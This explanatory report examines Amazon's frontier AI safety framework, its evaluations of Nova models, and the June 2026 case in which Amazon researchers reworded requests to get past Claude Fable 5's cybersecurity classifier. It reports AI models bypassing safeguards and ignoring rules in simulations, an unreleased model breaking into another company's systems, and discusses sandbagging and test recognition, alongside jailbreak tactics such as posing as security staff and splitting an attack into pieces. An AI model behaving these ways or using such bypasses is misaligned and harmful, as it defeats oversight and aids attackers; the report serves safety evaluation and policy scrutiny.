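Amazon then runs a *safeguards evaluation*, testing the model again with the measures in place. Senior leadership reviews the results as part of what Amazon calls a "go/no-go decision". Amazon promises to publish information about the evaluation when it launches an approved model, for example in a service card, a document that describes a model for customers. It first did so with Nova Premier. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, 2025) declared that model safe for public release.

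Amazon does not promise any particular level of detail in the information it publishes. It promises to publish only when it launches a model, so it could decide against releasing a dangerous model without telling anyone outside the company that the model existed.

### A model that fails its second evaluation

Suppose Amazon trains a new model that does unusually well on hacking benchmarks. It recruits 40 computer science graduates for an uplift study and gives half of them the model. Of the 20 who have it, 12 find a new flaw in widely used software and build an automated attack. Only one of the other 20 does. Amazon has no numerical threshold for "material" uplift, but few people would dispute that this difference qualifies.

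The testers report the result, and the senior leaders approve a plan. Engineers train the model to refuse requests for attacks and add filters on requests and answers. Red teamers then try to get around the new safeguards. They obtain a working attack in 30 of 100 attempts by posing as a company's own security staff and asking for one piece of the attack at a time.

Under the framework, safeguards fail if they do not prevent "reliable elicitation" of the ability by malicious actors. Whether a 30% success rate is reliable depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, an attacker who tries ten times has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of succeeding at least once. That should count as a failure, and Amazon would then be unable to release the model until it had added better safeguards.

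If Amazon's engineers improved the filters and cut the success rate of each attempt to 5%, someone who tried ten times would still have about a 40% chance of getting past them at least once, and someone who tried 50 times would have about a 92% chance. The safeguards would therefore be adequate only if Amazon could spot people who keep trying and close their accounts. Amazon has not set a maximum success rate, and neither had any of the other companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues examined. The senior leaders would therefore have to decide whether 5% was low enough.

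Repeated attempts may be hard to spot. Amazon wrote in October 2025 that it uses automated systems to watch for misuse after release, but also that Bedrock does not store or review customers' prompts. This helps privacy, and a filter can still block a request as it arrives. But an attacker who spreads a task over many harmless-looking requests is difficult to catch without some record of the earlier ones.

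The framework doesn't limit how many times Amazon can repeat this cycle or require it to bring in new testers. If engineers build filters against the specific tricks the red teamers used, and the same people then try the same tricks again, a pass is weak evidence that the model is safe.

### What the framework leaves out

The framework restricts deployment but does not require Amazon to stop training a model or using it internally, however badly the safeguards perform. Before the hypothetical model had adequate safeguards, Amazon's own engineers could use it, and Amazon could train a more capable successor. The framework contains no equivalent of Amazon's Seoul pledge to end development in some cases.

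Internal use is subject to some safeguards, since the security measures should make a dangerous model harder to steal. They would do less to prevent harm caused by the model itself, as when OpenAI's unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test.

Amazon is a little unclear about what it means by "deployment". In some places it promises not to deploy an inadequately protected model, and in others not to deploy one *publicly*. Amazon could argue that releasing a model to a few chosen customers for a trial is not public deployment.

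The rules cover only models that Amazon develops. When it sells another company's model through Bedrock, the framework doesn't require it to run a maximal capability evaluation or to hold the model back. AWS's *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers* reports that customers regularly ask for the latest models as quickly as possible after release, which puts commercial pressure on Amazon not to delay. Amazon can rely to some extent on the developers' own rules, but not every developer has them. The December 2025 version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral, whose models Amazon sells, among the companies that had signed the Seoul commitments but not published a framework.

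Amazon's senior leaders also judge the test results and make the decision. Outside testers only provide evidence, as METR and a firm called Nemesys Insights did when, Amazon told the OECD, each evaluated Nova Premier in one area. The executive who leads the model team is among the first to receive the report. In June 2026 that was probably Peter DeSantis, who hoped Amazon's models would match the leading ones within a year. The framework gives nobody outside management the power to overrule him and his colleagues if they choose to go ahead with a dangerous launch, though he may be willing to delay one.

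The most serious gap may be that Amazon has no threshold for a model that acts against its operators' intentions. Its thresholds cover abilities that could cause significant harm "if misused", and most of its safety measures are designed to stop malicious users. A model would not reach a threshold by hiding its abilities from testers or resisting shutdown. The threshold for automated AI research covers part of this danger, because a model that could build its own successors would be hard to control. But a model could deceive people long before it could replace a laboratory of researchers.

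Other companies have gone further than Amazon on loss of control. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* treats it as one of three areas of catastrophic risk, alongside cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind has set levels for a model's ability to reason its way around human control, although it calls them exploratory, as Stelling and colleagues noted. No company has a proven test for this kind of behaviour, which would explain why Amazon left it out in early 2025, but that is a weaker excuse after the incidents of 2026.

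### Has Amazon revised it?

Amazon promised to revisit the framework at least once a year, so a review was due by February 2026. There is no known 2026 revision, so the 2025 text still appears to apply. Amazon may have reviewed the framework and changed nothing, since it promised to update it only "as necessary". In its December 2025 list, METR marked the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as updated, but not Amazon's.

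More companies revised their rules in 2026 as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, named Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published fuller frameworks. Amazon's absence from that list proves little by itself, because the institute's previous index had not assessed the company.

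California's SB 53 is the law most likely to force Amazon to revise its framework. It requires large frontier developers to publish one and review it every year, as National Law Review explained. Most of the law's duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Only a few models had passed that level in late 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Amazon easily meets the revenue test but may not have trained a model with that much computation.

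If SB 53 does apply to Amazon, the 2025 text of its framework would probably not meet the law's requirements. Stelling and colleagues wrote that frameworks under SB 53 must also describe how a company manages risk from internal deployment, which Amazon's framework barely addresses.

### How outsiders have scored it

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge scored Amazon's earlier safety policy at 58% and Anthropic's at 82%. It found Amazon's policy short and less detailed than others. It praised the section on the physical security of data centres but deducted marks because Amazon had not committed to third-party audits or to sharing more information with governments.

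Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses how AI companies manage risk, have produced the most detailed scoring of the framework itself. They compared twelve companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, using 65 criteria in four equally weighted groups. On each criterion, a company could score from 0%, if its framework did not mention the subject, to 100%, for an exemplary commitment. One of two researchers gave each initial score, and two others checked all the scores for consistency.

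Amazon scored 18%, the same as Microsoft and the median. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The table's right-hand column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best commitment that any of the twelve companies had made on each criterion.

| | Amazon | Median | Anthropic | Best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 11% | 16% | 26% | 47% |
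| Analysing and evaluating risks | 16% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Treating risks | 23% | 21% | 41% | 54% |
| Governance | 22% | 20% | 49% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 18% | 34% | 51% |

The low marks partly reflect the standard the researchers chose. They described it as aspirational, and nuclear power companies have had decades to develop their methods. The comparison between companies is more useful than the percentages. The researchers disclosed a possible bias in that comparison, because SaferAI had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third.

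Amazon did worst on identifying risks. It gave no reason for choosing its three areas, or for leaving out others that researchers often discuss, such as loss of control and the use of AI to manipulate people. The researchers also saw the single threshold in each area as a sign of immaturity. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta have several levels, so their precautions can increase as a model becomes more dangerous. Under Amazon's framework, a model just below the threshold triggers none of the extra measures.

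Amazon did better on how it makes decisions. Its procedure for go/no-go decisions earned 75%, the joint highest mark, because it sets out who decides and on what basis. But Amazon scored zero for internal audit and for board oversight. It was also among the eight companies that scored 25% or less on commitments to halt development when safeguards fall short, while four others scored 50%.

Amazon scored 74% for protecting its models from theft, the highest of any company. The researchers were impressed by the detail of its security practices and by its use of mathematical proofs to check critical software. Amazon scored only 25% for its safeguards against misuse by customers. It had listed these safeguards without saying which ones a model would need at each level of ability.

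Amazon's security score raises its total considerably. With a median score for security, its result for treating risks would fall from 23% to about 15%. Good security matters because someone who stole a model could remove every other safeguard. But customers can misuse a model that Amazon sells them without stealing it. The framework is strongest on theft, which a public release does little to make more likely, and much weaker on the misuse that a release makes possible.

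Amazon does not appear to have replied publicly to these scores. It could fairly object that Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written in their frameworks. The researchers acknowledged that a company would score too low if it tested carefully but wrote little, and too high if it ignored its own impressive document. For instance, Amazon received 0% for commitments to check that its safeguards keep working, although it told the OECD that it monitors models continuously after release.

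## What tests of Amazon's models have found

Before Ergo, its newest model, Amazon appears to have published full severe-risk reports on only two models, Nova Premier in July 2025 and Nova 2 Lite in January 2026. Amazon concluded that both were safe to release because neither reached any of the three thresholds in its Frontier Model Safety Framework. Some of the underlying results were less reassuring, and Amazon deserves credit for publishing them.

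### Nova Premier

Amazon's team started with automated benchmarks on chemical and biological weapons. Nova Premier correctly answered 84% of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and 66% of those about chemistry, only slightly more than the older Nova Pro. The difference was much larger on laboratory procedure. Given a protocol with one deliberate mistake, Nova Premier picked the right correction 48% of the time and Nova Pro 34%, as Krishna reported.

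Nemesys Insights, the outside firm that worked with Amazon in this area, then gave Nova Premier 120 prompts about biology, and three experts scored each answer blind. The model refused 17% of the prompts outright, partly deflected 18% and answered the other 65% (78 prompts) directly. The experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts it should definitely not answer. Amazon reported a false-negative rate of 61%, which would fit if the experts had marked about 72 of the 120 prompts as ones it should definitely not answer.

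The direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed an ability that was "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the biological threshold. That threshold requires reliable help for a non-expert, so incomplete advice is a fair reason to place Nova Premier below it. But Nemesys did not run an uplift study. Its analysis also covered only biology, and Amazon reported no expert test of the model's help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

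Nova Premier showed more knowledge of hacking than Nova Pro, but the two models had about the same success rate in Amazon's practical test. The test consisted of 40 *capture-the-flag* challenges, in which the solver has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Amazon's security staff then tried to get Nova Premier to write malware and find unknown software flaws. They reported that the model or its filters blocked malicious requests, but gave no scores.

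That finding is about safeguards, while Amazon's threshold is based on what a model is able to do. Content filters also stopped the model before it could finish at least one capture-the-flag challenge. The tests therefore mixed ability with safeguards, which Amazon's framework separates.

The evidence on automated AI research is stronger. Amazon ran Nova Premier on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks, and gave METR the full records for six of the tasks. METR rescored the solutions by hand and found that each one either didn't work or was much worse than a reference solution. The model was so far from replacing human researchers that moderate testing errors would not have changed the conclusion.

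Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model cooperated or competed on a research goal. Other AI models judged whether the copies used tools unsafely, bypassed safeguards or ignored the rules of the simulation. The judges flagged Nova Premier in 56% of scenarios and Nova Pro in 33%, a gap too large to attribute to chance if the scenarios were equally hard. Krishna suggested that a more capable model's interactions are more complex and so include more behavior that a judge might flag.

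Amazon reviewed this behaviour and found that none of it crossed a threshold. But Amazon has no threshold for a model that acts against its operators' intentions, so it is hard to see how any result in these simulations could have stopped the release.

Amazon wrote that "external reviewers concur" that Nova Premier is safe for public release with its current safeguards, but the reviewers' conclusions were narrower. Nemesys examined biology, METR examined automated research, and Amazon named no outside reviewer for hacking.

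### Nova 2

In December 2025, Amazon released Nova 2 Lite, a cheaper model that can spend extra time reasoning before it answers. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) compares the model with its predecessors on the same benchmarks and adds a virology benchmark. The table shows each model's score.

| | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
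|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting an error in a laboratory protocol | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Longer written answers about protocols | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 15% | 30% | 29% |

Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access, so both of Amazon's newer models beat them. The result suggests that the models can supply some knowledge that a non-expert would struggle to look up, though a working experiment takes much more than good written answers.

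The biggest change was in the tests with people. Nemesys ran an uplift study with nearly 800 participants and again concluded that the model was below the overall threshold, but it found a "meaningful performance uplift" for radiological weapons. The model's help improved the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. In response, Amazon strengthened its filters and monitoring for those subjects.

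Amazon's framework did not require that response, because the model had not reached a threshold. The study did what a safety test should do by prompting Amazon to act anyway. But Amazon did not publish the size of the uplift or repeat the study with the new filters in place, so outsiders can't tell how much of the problem the filters fixed. The finding also shows a gap in the earlier testing, since Amazon had released Nova Premier without reporting any expert test on radiological weapons.

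AWS wrote in *Amazon Nova 2 Lite*, a service card for customers dated 2 December 2025, that it saw no indications that the model increased access to information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats compared with internet searches, scientific articles and paid experts. The card and the January report could both be right if a paid expert would have helped the report's participants as much as the model did, though few would-be attackers could hire one.

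It is also possible that Nemesys had not finished its study at launch. In its December technical report on the Nova 2 family, Amazon wrote that "current evaluations" placed the models below this threshold "while we continue our assessments". Amazon has not said whether it added the radiological filters before or after customers got the model, which matters because the company wants testing to come before release.

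Amazon tested hacking more realistically than before by connecting Nova 2 Lite to practice networks, where it worked alone, then with extra information, and then as an assistant to a person. People using the model did marginally better in cloud security, within 10% of what people managed without it. Amazon's testers judged that the model gave moderately skilled attackers no material help in finding new, valuable flaws. On the 40 capture-the-flag challenges, it beat Nova Pro by 7.5%, which would be three challenges if Amazon meant percentage points.

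For automated research, METR again concluded that the model was below the threshold, and this time Amazon published METR's full statement. METR wrote that it had relied "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us", so it checked Amazon's work without running the model itself. Amazon published no figures from simulations like those in which judges had often flagged Nova Premier, so readers cannot tell whether that behaviour became more or less common.

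Other Nova 2 models got less public scrutiny. Amazon's technical report places Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni below all three thresholds but doesn't give their scores on the threshold tests. Nemesys and METR assessed Pro, but Amazon mentioned no outside severe-risk assessment of Omni. Customers could try Omni in a preview from 2 December, according to AWS's *Introducing Amazon Nova 2 Omni in Preview* (2025). But Amazon promised safety reports on later Nova models only when they became generally available.

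A report on Omni may never appear. *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amazon began winding down most of the Nova family, including Premier and Omni, in July 2026. Existing customers kept their access. In August, AWS was promoting Nova 2 Lite, the voice model Nova 2.5 Sonic and a model for searching documents and images. Of those three, only Nova 2 Lite has a known severe-risk report.

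### PRISM Eval and ActiveFence

Amazon also asked two outside companies to test how well Nova Premier refuses harmful requests on subjects from hate speech to weapons. Amazon reported in *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier’s safety* that Nova Premier had performed best.

PRISM Eval used an automated tool that keeps changing its approach until a model produces harmful content, and counted the attempts this took. A higher count means that harmful content is harder to elicit.

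| | Average attempts before harmful content |
|---|---|
| Nova Pro | 52 |
| Nova Premier | 43 |
| Claude 3.5 (second version) | 37.7 |
| Claude 3.7 with extended thinking | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 6.5 |

Nova Premier did better than every rival in the comparison but worse than Nova Pro, an older, less capable Amazon model. An average of 43 attempts means PRISM's tool usually succeeded in the end. Needing that many attempts would discourage a casual user but not an attacker with similar software.

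ActiveFence, since renamed Alice, had human testers write prompts in eight categories, including safety, fairness and privacy. They flagged 12.0% of Nova Premier's answers, compared with 20.6% for Claude 3.7 and 22.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Amazon did not say how many prompts they used. A gap of that size could plausibly be due to chance with 100 prompts, but almost certainly not with 1,000. Alice's *Validate Model Safety and Benchmark Against Competitors for Responsible Deployment* (2026) says the testers found weaknesses that automated tests would have missed, but does not describe those weaknesses.

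Both companies had reasons to please Amazon. PRISM's chief executive said he hoped for a long-term partnership, and ActiveFence used the work to advertise its services. Their numbers may still be right, but Amazon chose the testers and decided what to publish. The *Amazon Transparency Report*, from Stanford University's CRFM, scores how much Amazon discloses about its models rather than how safely they behave.

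PRISM's test is stronger because Amazon could not see the prompts. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they know, even by accident if the questions end up in its training data. Rohit Prasad, then Amazon's AI chief, gave a similar reason for dismissing public rankings of AI models' abilities. "None of these benchmarks are real," he said in Sources' *Amazon's anti-benchmark AI bet* (2025).

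The same problem affects safety tests, but the direction of the error depends on what the test measures. If a model has already seen the questions in a test of hazardous biology knowledge, it will look more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the safe side, but having seen the prompts in a refusal test will make it look safer than it is.

While Amazon was building Nova 2, software from Chatterbox Labs tested each major version. Amazon's engineers learned where the model was weak but not which prompts had exposed the weaknesses. *Testing GenAI models alongside model builds*, by Dupuy, Battersby and colleagues, reported that safety did not reliably improve from one version to the next. Engineers had to keep adjusting the model so that it refused harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. PRISM's results fit this finding, since both Nova Premier and Claude 3.7 failed sooner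 than the models before them.

### What a clean result can prove

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 1,000 test prompts. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would pass less than 5% of the time, so the test puts the rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence.

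As a rule of thumb, if a model passes every trial in a test, the upper limit on its failure rate is three divided by the number of trials. If Nova Premier had refused all 120 of Nemesys's prompts, its failure rate on such prompts could still have been as high as about 2.5%. Even a rate of 0.3% allows up to 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Amazon would need about three million trials without a failure to support a claim of less than one failure in a million.

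According to AWS's service card, Nova 2 Lite answered safely on "over 98%" of 6,400 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, on subjects such as self-harm and animal abuse. At that rate, more than 100 answers could have been unsafe.

Testers also have to recognise failures, and in large tests they usually use another AI model to do this. The team testing Nova 2 had to keep updating its automated judge to hold its accuracy above 95%, according to the software company Red Hat's account of the project. That is accurate enough to compare two models that fail often, but it doesn't show that the judge can detect rare failures. If a model fails 0.3% of the time, a judge that calls every answer safe is 99.7% accurate but misses every failure.

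The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers made their 1,000 prompts by rewording 50 basic requests, the model may respond the same way to every version of a request. In the worst case, there are only 50 independent trials, and the upper limit rises from 0.3% to about 6%.

Most importantly, attackers do not choose their requests at random. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets past a model's safeguards every time. A random test of 1,000 phrasings has a 99.9% chance of missing it. Once someone finds that phrasing and posts it online, it will work every time for everyone who copies it.

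Nova Premier's results differed widely between testers. ActiveFence flagged 12% of the model's answers across eight broad categories, while Nemesys got direct answers to 65% of its prompts about biology. Neither figure is the model's overall failure rate, and a customer or regulator who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

Tests also cover some users better than others. Nova 2 Lite supports more than 200 languages, but AWS says its guardrails are intended only for the 15 languages it has optimised the model for.

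### Abilities that tests fail to draw out

A score on a test of dangerous ability is a minimum, since it records only what the testers got the model to do. Someone with more time, better tools or more skill may get it to do more. When a test result falls well below what a model can do, researchers call it *under-elicitation*.

In Amazon's own tests on a benchmark of real software problems, its models scored higher when they could use more computing power on each problem and were connected to purpose-built software. Nova 2 Lite rose from 53.6% in its basic setup to 64.5%, and Nova 2 Pro rose from 61.5% to 70.0%. A hacking test that used only the basic setup could underestimate a model by a similar amount.

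There are hints that this happened with Nova 2 Lite. It scored 32.5% on tasks that involve typing commands into a computer, compared with Nova Premier's 11.3%, and 91% on a mathematics competition, compared with Premier's 17%. Yet its scores for dangerous abilities barely differed from Premier's. One innocent explanation is that the biology tests depend more on knowledge than on reasoning, and that Amazon removes hazardous material from its training data. This explanation is weaker for hacking, which draws on many of the same skills as programming.

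Krishna and colleagues wrote that Nova 2 Lite analysed weaknesses well but often did not turn them into working attacks, which they described in places as the model "maintaining operational boundaries". The model may have lacked the ability to build the attacks, or it may have been held back by a safeguard that an attacker might get past. The researchers did not say whether they had switched off the filters for these tests.

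In 2025, METR noticed that filters were active during Nova Premier's simulations and advised Amazon to repeat some tests without them, although it saw no sign that refusals were hiding greater ability. For Nova 2 Lite, Amazon gave METR extra information to help rule out "severe under-elicitation", and METR said this had increased its confidence. A milder underestimate is still possible. It would matter little for automated research, where the model was far below the threshold, but it could matter more for weapons or hacking.

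Customers can also train Nova 2 Lite further on their own data, which may bring out abilities Amazon never saw. METR thought modest training of this kind was unlikely to change its verdict on Nova Premier. AWS makes customers responsible for testing the models they customise, but a customer who intends to misuse a model will not report the results.

One remedy is a buffer, which means acting when a test result comes close to a threshold, before the model reaches it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, companies' frameworks differ in the buffers they leave and in how often they require tests. Amazon's framework has no buffer, but the company's response to the radiological finding worked like one. Making that response a rule would protect against tests that score a model too low.

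### Models that recognise a test

Apollo Research warned that a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. Such a model may also do badly on purpose to appear less capable, which researchers call *sandbagging*. METR looked for signs of sabotage and strategic deception in Nova Premier's simulations and found none. However, the scenarios were fictional, and a model good at spotting tests would have had many clues that it was being tested.

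Nova Premier probably wasn't hiding much ability, though. It made elementary mistakes on the engineering tasks, including submitting a solution that crashed when the grader ran it. Such mistakes will become less reassuring as Amazon's models improve, because a model that was good at deliberately underperforming would make mistakes that looked just as ordinary.

For Nova 2, Amazon and its partners built a benchmark for deceptive reasoning. Amazon reported strong performance but gave no score. Neither of its severe-risk reports includes a measure of whether the model could tell a test from real use.

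Outsiders would have trouble measuring whether Nova 2 Lite suspects it is being tested. One of the simplest ways to detect this is to read the reasoning a model writes before its answer, which sometimes mentions the suspicion. Amazon hides Nova 2 Lite's reasoning from customers and replaces it with the word "redacted", so an independent tester who rents the model through Bedrock sees only the answer.

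## How Amazon's test of Claude Fable 5 led to its withdrawal

In June 2026, Amazon's researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which Amazon was already selling, and found a way past some of its safeguards. Three days after the model's release, the US government issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw it worldwide for nearly three weeks.

### One model in two versions

In April, Anthropic had given an earlier model, Claude Mythos, only to selected organisations. Mythos was unusually good at finding *vulnerabilities*, software flaws that attackers can use, and combining them into complete attacks. These organisations used it to repair their own software first. Amazon and Microsoft were among the 12 launch partners of this programme, Project Glasswing, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

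On 9 June, Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale and released Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Both run on the same new model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Anyone who got completely past Fable 5's safeguards could therefore use the model's hacking skills, which Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell.

Anthropic, government testers and several private organisations had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). SC Media reported that the safeguards blocked every offensive hacking task when testers did not try to evade them, and that more than 1,000 hours of red teaming produced a handful of successful jailbreaks. Anthropic warned at the launch that people would find more.

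AWS listed Fable 5 on Amazon Bedrock the same day (AWS News Blog, *Anthropic Claude Fable 5 on AWS*, 2026). AWS told customers that the model had "strong safeguards designed to make it safe for broader use". It also told them that to use the model, they had to let Bedrock keep their data and share it with Anthropic, which required 30 days' retention. Bedrock does not normally store prompts, but Anthropic wanted the data to investigate jailbreaks.

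### From Amazon's report to the government's order

Amazon's researchers found that they could reword their requests to get Fable 5 to identify vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have stopped it from looking for. Anthropic later confirmed the report and added that in one case the model had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. Amazon notified Anthropic promptly, according to Herrera and Nolan.

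Only unnamed sources have described what Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, did next. Two people familiar with Amazon gave Herrera and Nolan the fullest account. On Thursday 11 June, Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call they had arranged for another purpose. The officials encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other laboratories.

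Other news organisations reported parts of the same story. According to GeekWire, The Information was first, citing two people familiar with the conversations. The Wall Street Journal, also citing unnamed sources, reported that Jassy told Bessent and others that Amazon's researchers had used Fable 5 to obtain information that could help in cyberattacks. Reuters cited only one unnamed source for its report that Jassy had raised concerns.

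Amazon neither confirmed nor denied any of this. Its spokesperson said that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that the company does not share the details. That answer suggests that officials approached Amazon, whereas in Herrera and Nolan's account Jassy raised the matter himself.

At least five other companies also contacted officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Axios did not name them or describe what they had found.

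Accounts of Friday 12 June conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time that gave it 90 minutes to take down both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but no details of the threat. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company had received no earlier warning. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a Commerce Department order barring all foreign nationals from using either model without government approval.

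US export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered foreign customers in the United States and even Anthropic's foreign employees. The order did not require Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. They were offline by about 10 p.m. Jimmy Goodrich, a senior fellow at a University of California research institute, told Reuters that the order was "not well thought-out" because it stopped even Canadian and British staff from doing research at Anthropic.

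Amazon's report set off these events, but the officials it reached already distrusted Anthropic. Anthropic had quarrelled with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. Officials were also uneasy about the growing list of organisations with access to Mythos, and the National Security Agency had been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cited. CyberScoop reported that Senator Mark Warner asked whether "objective national security concerns" were really behind the order. Officials might well have responded to the same finding about another company's model by phoning the company and letting it fix the problem privately.

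Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday the talks had stalled. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July with a new safeguard.

### How Fable 5's safeguards work

Anthropic trains Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for signs of misuse. Amazon's researchers got around another safeguard, a *safety classifier*, which is a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers while someone is using the model and blocks those it classifies as dangerous.

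Cybersecurity requests are hard for the classifier to sort because much cybersecurity work is *dual use*, meaning that it helps both attackers and defenders. For example, a hospital's engineer and a criminal may both want to know whether a program has a vulnerability. Anthropic sorts such requests into four groups.

| Group | Example | What the classifier should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block it |
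| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a system as part of an authorised security test | Block it |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, or installing security updates | Allow it |

Under these rules, Anthropic blocks authorised testers' work because it cannot yet tell them from criminals. It plans to keep blocking it until it has better ways to give access only to people it trusts.

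It also blocks some requests that it rates as probably harmless. Anthropic calls this the *safety margin*. A company might do this deliberately to catch more harmful requests. Suppose a classifier gives every request a danger score from 0 to 100, and 20 of 10,000 requests are harmful. Blocking everything above 60 might catch 16 of the harmful requests and also block 100 harmless ones. Lowering the threshold to 30 might catch 19 harmful requests but block 700 harmless ones. The lower threshold would therefore catch three more harmful requests and produce 600 more *false positives*, harmless requests blocked by mistake.

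These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds generally. Harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones, so even a good classifier with a wide margin will mostly block people who meant no harm. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It knew this would frustrate users and accepted that so it could sell the model's other abilities widely.

The margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A user who fools the classifier slightly may get answers only to requests that Anthropic was blocking as a precaution, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor.

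When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the system tells the user and passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model that was already publicly available. A programmer whose harmless question sets off the classifier still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

After the June order, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic wrote that in the few cases that get through, the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, so it does not measure how well the classifier would block a new one. Anthropic also acknowledged that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not publish how many more.

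The benefit of this repair is unclear because users blocked by the new classifier are passed to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had found for Amazon, so those users can still get the same work done unless Opus 4.8's own safeguards intervene. The repair is worthwhile only if the technique could also have led Fable 5 to vulnerabilities that Opus 4.8 would miss.

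### Was the finding serious?

Anthropic argued that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Withdrawing Fable 5 would therefore not have stopped an attacker who wanted this kind of help.

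Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also spent two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government, and neither appears to have publicly disputed the result.

Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report, said the vulnerabilities in Amazon's test were either already publicly known or planted by the researchers. It is therefore not surprising that several models could find them, which limits the comparison. Anthropic wrote that the technique in the test exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. A harder test would use the same technique on software with vulnerabilities that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic would be right if Fable 5 found none of them, but the finding would be serious if it found most. Anthropic has not published such a test.

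Moussouris had read the report at Anthropic's request. She runs the security company Luta Security, helped write the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities, and sits on a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" and that trying would only make the model worse for defenders. She also argued that Amazon had not found a bypass, because the researchers had asked for the sort of help that defenders need every day.

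Her argument about defenders is stronger than her denial. She also wrote that Fable 5 had refused a direct request for a security review. If a safeguard blocks a request but rewording the request gets much the same help, the safeguard has failed, even when the help is harmless. Anthropic itself called the technique a bypass.

Other specialists mostly agreed that the finding was minor. Andrew Morris, who founded the security firm GreyNoise Intelligence, told the Wall Street Journal that Fable 5 had revealed bugs in at least four programs, but that this was "still a long way from dangerous cybersecurity information", GeekWire reported. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that Anthropic's most powerful models were good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good at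 these tasks". Moussouris wrote that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's report, so most of the signatories could not judge its evidence, and their letter is better evidence of how much defenders value such models than of whether the finding was minor.

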